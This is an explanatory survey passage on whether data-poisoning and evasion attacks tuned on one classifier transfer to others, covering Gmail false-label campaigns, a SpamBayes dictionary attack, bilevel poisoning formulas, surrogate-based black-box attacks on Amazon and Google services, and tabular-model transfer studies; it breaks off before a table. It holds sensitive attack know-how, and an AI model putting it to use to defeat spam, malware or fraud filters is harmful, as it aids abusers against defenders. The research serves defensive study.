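# Do Data-Manipulation Attacks Built for One Type of Classifier Work on Others?

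## What the attacker changes, and how the cost is counted

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, using a rule that a learning algorithm has fitted to labelled examples. A data-manipulation attack deliberately changes those examples, or the inputs the finished classifier receives, to cause errors. Attackers usually tune their changes against one learning algorithm, but the system they attack may well use another. Whether a defender gains anything by choosing one type of classifier over another depends partly on how much of the harm carries over and how much the attacker has to change to cause it.

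Spammers have tried to manipulate Gmail's spam filter with false labels. Users can click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", and *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Google used those clicks to compute sender-reputation scores and learn new filtering rules. Many users click rarely or never, so honest labels are scarce and a batch of false ones can have a large effect. Anyone can open an account, so Attenberg (2009) warned in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that spammers could join such a system and supply malicious labels. Bursztein (2018) reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that groups of spammers made at least four large-scale attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018 by marking masses of spam as "not spam". Gmail's filter combined a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and a reputation system, so the same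 false labels could reach quite different kinds of learners. Bursztein gives no figures for the damage to any of them.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning means manipulating the training data by flipping labels, as the Gmail spammers did, or by adding, editing or removing records. Evasion means manipulating an input at test time without changing the trained model. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who evades a filter by writing "che4p" for "cheap". Evasion helps only the message that the spammer rewrote, while poisoning changes the filter and so affects mail that the attacker never touched. Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to inputs they want the model to misclassify.

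Attackers also differ in whether they want to lower accuracy overall (an availability attack) or change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs (a targeted attack). In an early study of poisoning, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested one attack of each kind on SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter. For the availability attack, they sent emails that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter counted ordinary words as evidence of spam. With 101 such emails added to 10,000 training messages, it misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. For the targeted attack, they filled the emails with words that the attacker expected to find in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker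 who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification for 60% of the 20 messages tested.

The literature does not use these labels consistently. Nelson and colleagues call the blocked bid a "targeted availability" attack because they count any loss of legitimate mail as an availability violation. The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead classifies targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. For transfer, the breadth of the attacker's goal matters more than the label. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that availability poisoning is much harder to transfer between models than targeted poisoning, because a targeted attack has to change only a handful of predictions.

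### What each learner takes from its training data

A false record can do harm only through what the learning algorithm extracts from it, and the algorithms extract different things.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible margin between it and the nearest training records. The direction of the boundary is a weighted sum of the training records, and Biggio and colleagues explain that every record on its correct side beyond the margin has weight zero. An attacker who moves such a record without bringing it up to the margin therefore does not change the boundary. A kernel SVM replaces the dot product of two records with a similarity function, the kernel, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary in a richer feature space and a curved one in the original space. This boundary also depends on only a subset of the records.

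Logistic regression also draws a flat boundary, but it converts distance from the boundary into a probability. Every record affects the fitted weights, though records that the model already classifies correctly and confidently affect them less. The least-squares SVM has the same form as the SVM but penalises the squared gap between each record's score and its label, so nearly every record affects the fit, including those far from the boundary on the correct side.

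A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training records. The network also learns intermediate features during training, so a poisoned record can distort those features as well as the final boundary. The outcome also depends on the random initial weights.

The k-nearest-neighbours method stores the records without fitting a model to them, and gives a new input the most common label among the k stored records closest to it. A false label therefore affects only nearby inputs, and only when it changes which label is most common among their k neighbours.

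A decision tree repeatedly splits the records, each time by a threshold on one feature, choosing the split that makes the resulting groups purer. It gives each final group its majority label. The splits depend mainly on the order of the feature values, so a record with an extremely large value has little more effect than one just past the threshold. But a few false records that change an early split can change all the splits below it. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the records and features, and outputs the class that most of the trees predict.

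Naive Bayes counts how often each feature value occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent within a class. Every added record changes the counts. SpamBayes, a close relative, gives each word a score that, before smoothing, is the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 5 of 5,000 spam emails and 45 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.10. After the filter trains on 101 emails from the dictionary attack, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to about 0.70. The same attack changes a common word's score much less, because 101 extra occurrences add little to its count.

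### Poisoning as two nested problems

Evasion poses a single optimisation problem. The model stays fixed, and the attacker moves the input x to a nearby x′, within some distance ε, so as to make the model's error on x′ as large as possible. Poisoning is harder because the model changes in response to the attack. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another, and later work has kept that structure. For an availability attack it reads:

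Outer problem (the attacker): choose D′ from F(D, B) to maximise L(V, w\*)

Inner problem (the learner): w\* is the w that minimises T(D′, w)

The symbols mean the following.

- D is the clean training set, a list of records, each with features x and a label y.
- B is the budget, the most that the attacker may change.
- F(D, B) is the collection of all training sets that the attacker can produce from D without exceeding B, and D′ is the one that the attacker picks.
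- w stands for the parameters of the model, for example the weights of a linear classifier.
- T is the training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm makes as small as it can, and w\* is the model it arrives at after training on D′.
- V is a set of clean records that the attacker holds back for measuring success.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions on V get worse.

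In the Gmail case, D′ is the stream of messages with some labels flipped, and w\* is the filter after its next retraining. In a targeted attack, the outer problem is instead to find a D′ that makes the model mislabel the chosen inputs while still classifying V correctly, so that nobody notices.

The nesting explains why so many published attacks are specific to one learner. To improve a poisoned record step by step, the attacker needs to know how L changes when the record moves. Most of that change is indirect, because moving the record changes the trained w\*, which in turn changes the predictions on V. Retraining the model for every trial step would be slow. If T is convex and smooth enough, the attacker can calculate the change in w\* without retraining. The slope of T is zero at w\* and must still be zero after the record moves a little and the learner retrains, which is enough to determine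 how far w\* shifts. Mei and Zhu derived the resulting formulas for SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression, and Demontis and colleagues derived their own for logistic regression.

The shortcut works only when there is a slope to follow. Mei and Zhu leave label flips aside because a label jumps from one class to the other. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in their survey of poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, that finding the best set of labels to flip is computationally intractable, so attackers use heuristics. Decision trees and random forests have no usable slope either. An attacker can use special-purpose methods against them. Demontis and colleagues point out that the attacker can also tune the attack on a differentiable model and hope that it works on the forest.

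### Surrogates, victims and what the attacker knows

The surrogate is the model the attacker tunes the attack on, and the victim is the model the attack is used against. Transfer is the effect of an attack on a victim that differs from the surrogate.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters, and so can tune the attack on the victim itself without a separate surrogate. Few real attackers know that much, but the setting gives an estimate of the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks most of this knowledge, but papers define the term differently, which affects what an experiment can prove. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers with minimal knowledge, who may be able to send queries to the system and see its answers. The black-box attacker of Demontis and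 colleagues cannot send queries, but knows which features the victim uses and can gather data from the same source. Vassilev and colleagues list those two assumptions as typical of grey-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box. Biggio and colleagues study a "limited knowledge" attacker who also knows the victim's learning algorithm and lacks only its training data and fitted parameters.

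A surrogate can differ from its victim in its training data alone, or in its learning algorithm as well. Demontis and colleagues used separate training data in every case. To attack classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, they trained the victim on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others. They tuned the altered test images on the surrogate, then presented them to the victim, which they had never queried. Because the training data differ, an attack built on one SVM and used against another still counts as transfer. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks rely on surrogates of this sort.

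### Three measures of harm, and how to read a transfer matrix

Researchers report the strength of an attack in three ways, and readers easily take one for another.

Damage at a fixed budget is the rise in the victim's error when the attacker may change, say, 5% of the labels. Attack cost is the smallest budget that achieves a stated goal, such as doubling the error. Both can be read off a curve of error against budget. When the curves of two learners cross, which one looks weaker can depend on the measure. In evasion research, an attacker can likewise look for either the most confident mistake within a given distance or the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Demontis and colleagues chose confident mistakes because those transfer better.

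The surviving share is the damage an attack does after transfer, divided by the damage a white-box attack does to the same victim at the same budget. For small evasion changes, this ratio reduces to gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the direction of input change that raises the surrogate's loss fastest and the direction that raises the victim's loss fastest.

A transfer matrix contains the data needed for two of the three. Its rows are surrogates and its columns are victims. Each cell gives the victim's accuracy or error under attack. In the invented example below, the attacker always flips 5% of the labels, and the diagonal cells show white-box attacks.

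| Labels tuned against | Error of victim A | Error of victim B | Error of victim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Surrogate A | 22% | 14% | 13% |
| Surrogate B | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| Surrogate C | 13% | 14% | 14% |

Each column covers one victim, so comparing the entries in a column shows which surrogate produces the most effective attack on that victim. Each row covers one attack, but differences along a row also reflect how fragile each victim is to begin with. The row without an attack is needed to measure the damage, because an error of 14% is a large increase for a victim that started at 4% and a small one for a victim that started at 13%.

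The matrix does not include attack cost, because measuring it requires further runs at other budgets. The comparison of the three learners below adds invented values for it.

| Learner | Rise in error at 5% flipped labels (white-box) | Labels to flip for a 20-point rise (white-box) | Share of white-box damage that survives transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | 12% | 25% |
| B | 8 points | 8% | 50% |
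| C | 4 points | 16% | 75% |

Learner A looks weakest by damage at a fixed budget, learner B by attack cost and learner C by surviving share, and all three figures are correct. A's error rises quickly and then levels off, while B's rises little at first and then sharply. C has the highest surviving share largely because the white-box attack does it so little damage. When the attack is tuned on another learner, A and C each lose 3 points, which is a quarter of A's white-box damage and three quarters of C's. A defender who fears an outsider with a surrogate should look at the points lost after transfer, where B loses the most, with 4.

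Published matrices can be misread in other ways. Some give accuracy and others error, so a high number can be good or bad for the defender. The diagonal may show a true white-box attack, or one built on the same algorithm trained on other data. A cell off the diagonal can also show more damage than the diagonal cell in its column, because the white-box attack is usually not the best one available. Attackers rely on heuristics for label flips, and step-by-step searches can stall at a solution that is only locally best. A surrogate with a smoother loss therefore sometimes leads to a stronger attack than the victim's own model does, which puts the surviving share above 100%.

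### Why budgets do not convert into one another

All three measures require a unit for the attacker's budget. Studies use the share of labels flipped, the number of records added, or the distance features are moved, and there is no way to convert between these units.

Flipping a label leaves the record's features unchanged, so it stays among genuine data. An added record can lie anywhere the attacker's access allows, and how much its position matters depends on the learner. One extreme point can tilt a linear boundary, but in k-nearest neighbours it affects only inputs in its own remote region. Mei and Zhu express the rule "change at most B items" by counting the records that appear in only one of the two training sets, clean and manipulated. Taken literally, this counts a flipped label as two changes, since one record leaves and another enters, and an added record as one.

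The attacker's position often decides which kind of change is possible. Gmail's false reporters controlled labels, while in the SpamBayes experiments the attacker wrote the text of the emails and the victim always labelled them as spam. Counting messages understated the effort in those experiments, because dictionary emails that made up 2% of the messages contained six to seven times as many words as the whole original data set. Such an attack could be easy under a limit on messages but prohibitive under a limit on volume. Clean-label attacks, by contrast, keep every label correct and alter the features only slightly, but Cinà and colleagues observe that those meant to lower a neural network's overall accuracy typically assume the attacker can perturb a large fraction of the training set.

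Distances are also hard to compare with each other. Mei and Zhu took 101 yearly records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, which showed a downward trend, and computed the smallest change to the data that would make the fitted line flat. The best attack shifted all 101 points slightly when they measured the change by the sum of squared differences, but moved a single point a long way when they used the sum of absolute differences. The goal, the data and the learner (a linear regression, not a classifier) were the same in both cases.

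The efforts reported in the same paper for attacks on two classifiers don't show which classifier is harder to attack. Steering an SVM to a chosen set of weights took an effort of 370, and steering a logistic regression took 232. But the SVM was trained on 1,600 wines with 11 features and the logistic regression on 4,601 emails with 57, and the attacks had different goals. The effort formula also multiplies the squared change in the features by a weighting factor, which Mei and Zhu set to 0.1 for the SVM and 0.01 for logistic regression. If the reported efforts follow the formula as printed, the squared changes are about 7,400 for the SVM and 46,400 for logistic regression, so the attack on logistic regression made the larger change.

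## The view that attacks carry over to almost any learner

In its strongest form, this view is that the victim's learning algorithm hardly matters. An attacker can train any convenient model on the same task, alter inputs until that model misclassifies them, and expect other models to misclassify them too. A defender would gain nothing by keeping the algorithm secret or picking an unusual one. The evidence comes mainly from evasion attacks, which researchers can test on thousands of inputs without retraining the victim.

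*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) stated the view as two hypotheses. One was that transfer is consistently strong, both between models that share a learning algorithm and between models that don't. The other was that black-box attacks can work in practice against any unknown classifier. Earlier studies had mostly looked at pairs of models that included at least one neural network, so nobody knew much about transfer between, say, an SVM and a decision tree.

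### Five learners and a vote

Papernot and colleagues used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They compared a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the closest stored image. An attack succeeded if the target classifier labelled the image as any wrong digit.

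Each learner needed its own way of making altered images. For the neural network and logistic regression they used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x\* = x + ε · sign(slope of the loss at x)

Every pixel moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the model's loss. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an ε of 0.3 shifts each pixel by 30% of the full range. Nearest neighbours has no slope to follow, so Papernot and colleagues attacked a smoothed version in which every stored image counts towards the prediction, with closer images counting more. Their SVM consisted of ten two-way classifiers, one for each digit against all the others, and they pushed each image straight across the boundary of the classifier for its true digit. For the tree, they looked for a nearby final group with a different label and changed only the pixels that the tree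 checks on the way there.

They first measured transfer between models of the same type. They split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained five models of each type, one per set. Logistic regression did worst, with each model misclassifying more than 94% of the attack images made using any other. The neural networks misclassified at least 49% of each other's attack images. SVMs, trees and nearest neighbours held up better, although attacks still transferred noticeably between models of the same type.

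To test transfer between types, they trained one model of each type on all 50,000 images and added a sixth victim, an ensemble that outputs the digit that most of the other five choose. Of the images made on logistic regression, the SVM misclassified 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42%. The tree was the weakest victim overall, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on the surrogate. Despite the voting, the ensemble misclassified 44.14% of the images made on logistic regression. The neural network did much better, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%.

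### Attacks on Amazon and Google

In those experiments the attacker had the full training set. Papernot and colleagues then dropped that assumption. They uploaded MNIST to two commercial services, run by Amazon and Google, that train classifiers on customers' data. They then attacked the resulting models, treating them as unknown.

The attacker starts with 100 images, asks the service to label them and trains a surrogate model on the labels. The attacker then makes a variant of each image by shifting it in a direction to which the surrogate's output is sensitive, asks the service to label the variants and retrains the surrogate. The set doubles every round, so three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400. A refinement limits the number of new images in later rounds, which cuts six rounds to 2,000 queries. Finally, the attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate, with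 ε at 0.3, and sends the altered images to the service. The table gives the share of these images that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
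| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both services misclassified only about 8% of clean test images, so the attack caused nearly all of these errors. It also required very little knowledge of the services, which makes it the best practical argument for the view that attacks carry over to almost any learner.

This is weaker evidence that the type of victim doesn't matter. Papernot and colleagues later found a page in Amazon's documentation stating that the service uses logistic regression, the type they had already found most vulnerable. The attack with the logistic regression surrogate was therefore against a model of the same type. Google had not disclosed its method, but its model scored 92% on clean images, close to Amazon's 92.17%, and Papernot and colleagues suspected that it was also simple.

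Copying a victim through queries also worked better for some learners than for others. With the refined method, a neural network surrogate matched most victims on 77% to 83% of test labels, but it matched a decision tree on only about 48%. An SVM surrogate trained with a comparable method matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels and 11.98% of the neural network's, which is close to chance for ten digits.

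### Why different learners might make the same mistakes

A year later all three researchers joined a study of why attacks transfer between models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proposed that models trained on the same task have decision boundaries in nearly the same places, so an input pushed across one model's boundary usually crosses the other's as well.

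For a given image and a direction in which to change it, let m₁ be the distance to the surrogate's boundary, m₂ the distance to the victim's, and g the gap between them, |m₁ − m₂|. If the attacker moves the image by more than m₁ + g in that direction, it has crossed both boundaries, and the attack transfers unless the image has crossed back again. When g is small compared with m₁, an attacker who can fool the surrogate needs to move the image only a little farther to fool the victim.

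Tramèr and colleagues measured these distances for logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, on MNIST and on DREBIN, a data set of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless. For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance to the boundary. This held in the directions an attacker would choose, in random directions, and in the direction of the nearest real image of another class. In that last direction on MNIST, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away in straight-line distance, and the other two models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it.

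They also tested a neural network trained on adversarial examples, a common defence. They used an undefended network as the surrogate, and its boundary was 1.64 units away on average in the attack direction. The defence widened the average gap between the surrogate's boundary and the target's from 0.32 to 0.63 units. An attacker therefore needed about 2.27 units on average instead of 1.96, still well within the 5 units the experiment allowed.

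One of their results suggests that for some tasks the attacker needs no surrogate. They shifted every MNIST image of a three or a seven by 4 units, away from the average of its own class and towards the average of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one and from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network. It fell less for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, from 99.9% to 76%. On DREBIN, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the neural network.

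They also proved when such a shift must have some effect. Many classifiers can be written as w · φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into features and w weighs them. The proof requires that w point roughly from one class average to the other in feature space, and that φ preserve the direction of the shift well enough. Every accurate quadratic model for threes and sevens meets both conditions, so any accurate linear and quadratic pair shares this weakness. The convolutional network does not meet the second condition, which is consistent with its smaller loss.

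### When the boundaries differ

The same study contains a counterexample to the general claim. Attacks built on ordinary linear and quadratic models that distinguish threes from sevens transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel alone indicates the class, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and identify the class from the product.

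Both models were still easy to fool after training on the altered images. The usual small changes across the image fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both. Two accurate models can therefore both be easy to fool but have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues built this data set by hand and left open whether the same thing happens with any real data set.

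Some of their measurements on ordinary data also limit the claim. When the SVM was the surrogate, the gaps in the attack direction were much larger, probably because its one-digit-against-the-rest design poses a different problem for the attacker. Transfer also depended on the method of attack. On one neural network, they searched for smaller changes within the region around each image where the network behaves linearly. This search fooled that network on 93% of images, but only 17% of the successful changes transferred to a second network, compared with 95% for the simple gradient step.

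Even between neural networks, how well attacks transferred depended on the networks' design. Tramèr and colleagues counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which each image could be attacked. For a pair of simple networks, they found about 44 on the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the victim. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found about 15, and only 2 transferred.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends solely on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the altered input. That is close to a definition, since a model misclassifies an input precisely when the input falls on the wrong side of its boundary, and it doesn't explain why separately trained models would have boundaries in the same place. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019, as reported in the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods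 in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), that the data set itself contains patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb, and that different learners pick up the same ones.

### How far the digit experiments can be trusted

Papernot and colleagues' own matrix fits their first hypothesis poorly. They describe the neural network and nearest neighbours as resilient to attacks built on other learners, yet they conclude in their abstract that machine learning methods are vulnerable "regardless of their structure".

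An attacker who guesses that the victim is a neural network can use another network as the surrogate, since networks trained on separate images misclassified at least 49% of each other's altered images. The low rates of 0.82% to 38.27% for attacks on the network may also reflect the perturbation budget more than poor transfer. If that range includes images made on the network itself, even a direct attack fooled it less than 40% of the time. That experiment used an ε of 0.25 and 50,000 training images, while the tests between networks used an ε of 0.3 and 10,000 images.

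The budgets within the matrix weren't equal either. Papernot and colleagues tried to match them by the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. It averaged 11.5% for the attacks on the neural network, logistic regression and the SVM, but 1.05% for the attack on the tree, which they had no way to adjust. The matrix therefore can't show whether images made on the tree transfer badly because trees make poor surrogates or because the images had barely changed.

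The large budgets raise the opposite worry, that some victims would have failed on any change of that size. Papernot and colleagues report no error rates for random changes of equal size. The missing comparison matters most for the decision tree, which had the highest errors, because it relies on fixed thresholds for single pixels and the gradient attacks shifted every pixel at once. The later distance measurements help somewhat, since boundaries were farther away in random directions than in attack directions, but those measurements covered only logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks. The budgets in that later work were also large. Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes of 5 units on MNIST, where moving about 4 units towards a real image of another digit was enough to change logistic regression's answer.

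In the tests between different types of learner, every model was also trained on the same 50,000 images, whereas Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogate and the victim on separate data.

The definition of success was also lenient. The 2020 survey cites Liu and colleagues, who found in 2017 that images that several large models get wrong are easy to make, but that the models rarely agree on the wrong label the attacker wanted. This matters less for filters that only separate spam from legitimate mail or malware from harmless software, because each input has only one possible wrong label.

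A more basic limit is that all the figures in the 2016 study come from one set of digit images. Fraud detection and credit scoring use tables, whose columns mix amounts, counts and categories. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out that attacks using distance limits borrowed from image research often produce records that could not exist. For example, a small change to every column can leave a customer with two marital statuses or none. An attack that works only through such records provides little evidence about real systems.

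### Transfer between models of tabular data

A large recent test avoids most of these problems. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked nine models on three data sets, using each model in turn as the surrogate and as the victim. Five were neural networks designed for tables: RLN, STG, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME. Two were tree ensembles, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The last two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, were tabular foundation models, which are large networks that developers train in advance on artificial tables. The user supplies labelled records along with the new case, and the model predicts without further training.

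The data sets covered credit applications, web addresses that may be phishing, and the survival of intensive-care patients. Each had rules for what counts as a valid record, and the altered records had to follow them. The attack first followed the slope of the surrogate's loss, then ran an evolutionary search on the records it had failed to change. Against the tree ensembles, it used only the search. For every model, the attack could move a record a distance of at most 0.5.

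Djilani and colleagues report recall, the share of positive-class records that the victim classifies correctly. The table shows recall before and after the transferred attack for some of their pairs.

| Surrogate and victim | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME to random forest | 64.6% to 6.5% | 95.9% to 80.5% | 49.3% to 42.6% |
| TabNet to random forest | 64.6% to 28.1% | 95.9% to 87.5% | 49.3% to 11.9% |
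| Random forest to RLN | 68.1% to 40.3% | 94.4% to 77.8% | 77.5% to 77.5% |
| XGBoost to TabPFNv2 | 59.6% to 28.8% | 97.0% to 62.5% | 70.5% to 50.4% |
| TabPFNv2 to XGBoost | 67.9% to 32.7% | 97.4% to 53.1% | 80.4% to 57.3% |
| TabPFNv2 to VIME | 67.1% to 47.5% | 92.5% to 93.8% | 72.3% to 69.2% |

In one of the attacker's best results, records made on VIME cut the random forest's recall on the credit data to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly cut it only to 27.5%. This is presumably because VIME has a gradient to follow and the forest doesn't. Foundation models also worked as surrogates for tree ensembles. In another of the best results, records made on TabICL lowered the forest's recall on the intensive-care data from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%.

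Other attacks had little or no effect. Records made on the random forest did not change RLN's recall on the intensive-care data. On the phishing data, VIME did slightly better on records made on TabPFNv2 than on clean ones. On the credit data, records made on seven of the eight other models each lowered STG's recall by less than 5 percentage points.

The three matrices cover 216 combinations of data set, surrogate and victim in which the victim differs from the surrogate. Recall fell by at least 5 points in 181 of them, which supports a modest version of the general view, that transferred attacks usually do some harm. Severe harm was less common and depended heavily on the data. Recall fell by half or more in 34 of the 72 combinations on the credit data, but in only 7 on the phishing data and 1 on the intensive-care data. Part of the difference is that direct attacks also did less damage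 to most models on the intensive-care data. Djilani and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks are a real threat, but that their success varies widely.

They also tested how much an attacker gains from having the victim's own records, though only with each of the two foundation models as both surrogate and victim. On the credit data, TabPFNv2's recall fell from 59.6% to 9.2% when surrogate and victim used the same 10,000 labelled records, to 32.6% when the surrogate used a different sample from the same source, and to 46.0% when the surrogate had only a tenth of the victim's records. Changing the sample therefore removed almost half the attack's effect, even though the algorithm was the same. On the intensive-care data, recall fell from 70.5% to 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9% under the same three conditions, so the attacker hardly needed the victim's records. Experiments that share training data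 between surrogate and victim, as the 2016 study did, can therefore overstate transfer a great deal or only slightly.

Other recent papers show that many types of model are fragile, but not that attacks transfer between them. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates often above 95% against trees, forests and neural networks, but its attacks query each victim directly. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same eight manipulations, some of them poisoning, to TabPFN and XGBoost on 49 data sets. The most harmful one lowered average accuracy from 0.854 to 0.756 for TabPFN and from 0.828 to 0.737 for XGBoost. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for these two very different learners, but neither served as a surrogate for the other.

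Some researchers rely on transfer when they test defences. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, states the assumption cautiously, for models with similar architectures or decision boundaries. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) calls transfer across architectures a well-known fact and tests a random forest on inputs made on a convolutional neural network. Testing a forest this way can make it look much safer than it is. In Djilani and colleagues' intensive-care data, records made on the neural network RLN lowered a random forest's recall only from 49.3% to 46.9%, while a direct attack lowered it to 11.0%.

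## The view that transfer depends on the pair of learners

On the credit data, the records that Djilani and colleagues made using the network VIME cut a random forest's recall by 90% but the network STG's by only 6%. Demontis and colleagues explained such differences in 2019 by arguing that the damage after transfer depends on how sensitive the victim is to small changes, how closely the changes that hurt the surrogate match those that hurt the victim, and how much the surrogate varies with its training data. If they are right, an attacker gains a lot by choosing the surrogate well, and a defender can't judge how exposed a model is without considering which surrogates attackers are likely to use.

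### From the surrogate's gradient to the victim's loss

Suppose an attacker can move an input x a straight-line distance of at most ε. A model's gradient at x lists, for each feature of x, the rate at which the model's loss rises as that feature increases. Let s be the surrogate's gradient at x and v the victim's.

1. Approximate the victim's loss near x by a straight line. If the attacker changes the input by δ, the victim's loss rises by about δ · v, which means multiplying each feature's change by its slope and adding up the results.
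2. The attacker can't see v, so they choose the δ that raises the surrogate's loss most. This change points along s and uses the whole budget, so δ = ε · s / |s|, where |s| is the length of s.
3. Insert this δ into the expression from step 1:

Rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · (s · v) / |s| = ε · |v| · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, so cos θ is the gradient alignment. It is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the attacker works on the victim itself. The rise after transfer therefore cannot exceed ε · |v|, the rise in a white-box attack. The length of s cancels out, so to this approximation the surrogate's sensitivity does not affect the rise.

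For example, if the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the budget is 0.5, the attacker changes the input by (0.3, 0.4).

| Victim's gradient | Alignment | Rise in loss after transfer | Rise under a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

A direct attack does equal damage to the victims with gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3), but the transferred attack does almost as much damage to one and none to the other. Doubling a victim's gradient doubles the damage from both attacks, so the share of the direct attack's damage that survives transfer stays the same.

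The result also depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. If the limit applies to each feature separately (the L∞ norm), the best attack on the surrogate moves every feature by the full 0.5, which raises the loss of the victim with gradient (4, −3) by 0.5 out of a possible 3.5. If the limit applies to the sum of the changes (the L1 norm), the best attack changes only the second feature, where the surrogate's gradient is steepest. This raises the loss of the victim with gradient (4, 3) by 1.5 out of a possible 2, but it helps the victim with gradient (4, −3), whose loss falls by 1.5.

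The formula treats the surrogate as fixed, but the attacker trains it on whatever data they can collect and then searches for inputs where its loss is high. If training on a different sample from the same source would have produced a very different loss surface, those inputs may exploit a quirk of the sample that the victim doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues therefore added a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point across training samples. When this variance is low, the attack is more likely to exploit something the victim has also learned.

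### The same argument for poisoning

For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues kept the derivation and replaced the gradient. The slopes now measure how the victim's loss L on clean validation records changes when a poisoned record x moves a little and the learner retrains. With w for the model's parameters and T for its training objective, the new gradient is:

− (∂²T / ∂x ∂w) · (∂²T / ∂w²)⁻¹ · (∂L / ∂w)

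The first factor measures how strongly the poisoned record pushes the parameters to change. The middle one measures how easily the parameters move, which depends on how sharply the training objective curves around its minimum. The last measures how the validation loss depends on the parameters.

Regularisation is a penalty on large weights that developers add to the training objective to keep a model from fitting its training records too closely. A heavy penalty makes the parameters harder to move. In an SVM, the gradient is also proportional to the weight the learner gives the poisoned record, which tends to be smaller when regularisation is strong. Demontis and colleagues therefore expected strong regularisation to protect victims against poisoning as well as evasion.

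The poisoning formula covers less than the evasion formula. It describes the extra harm from moving a record, not the harm the record already does where it starts, and it doesn't apply to label flips.

### Evasion: how the surrogate's regularisation matters

Demontis and colleagues ran their evasion experiments on handwritten eights and nines with six learning algorithms: linear SVMs, SVMs with a curved boundary (using the RBF kernel), logistic regression, ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests. A ridge classifier draws a flat boundary by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each, except that for forests they limited the depth of the trees instead. They used all twelve models as victims and all except the forests as surrogates. The attacker altered each of 1,000 test images by a distance of up to 5, and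 they averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

The table gives the average error of the twelve victims at a distance of 2, which is about 7% of the full range per pixel if spread evenly. Without an attack, the victims' errors were between 1% and 3%.

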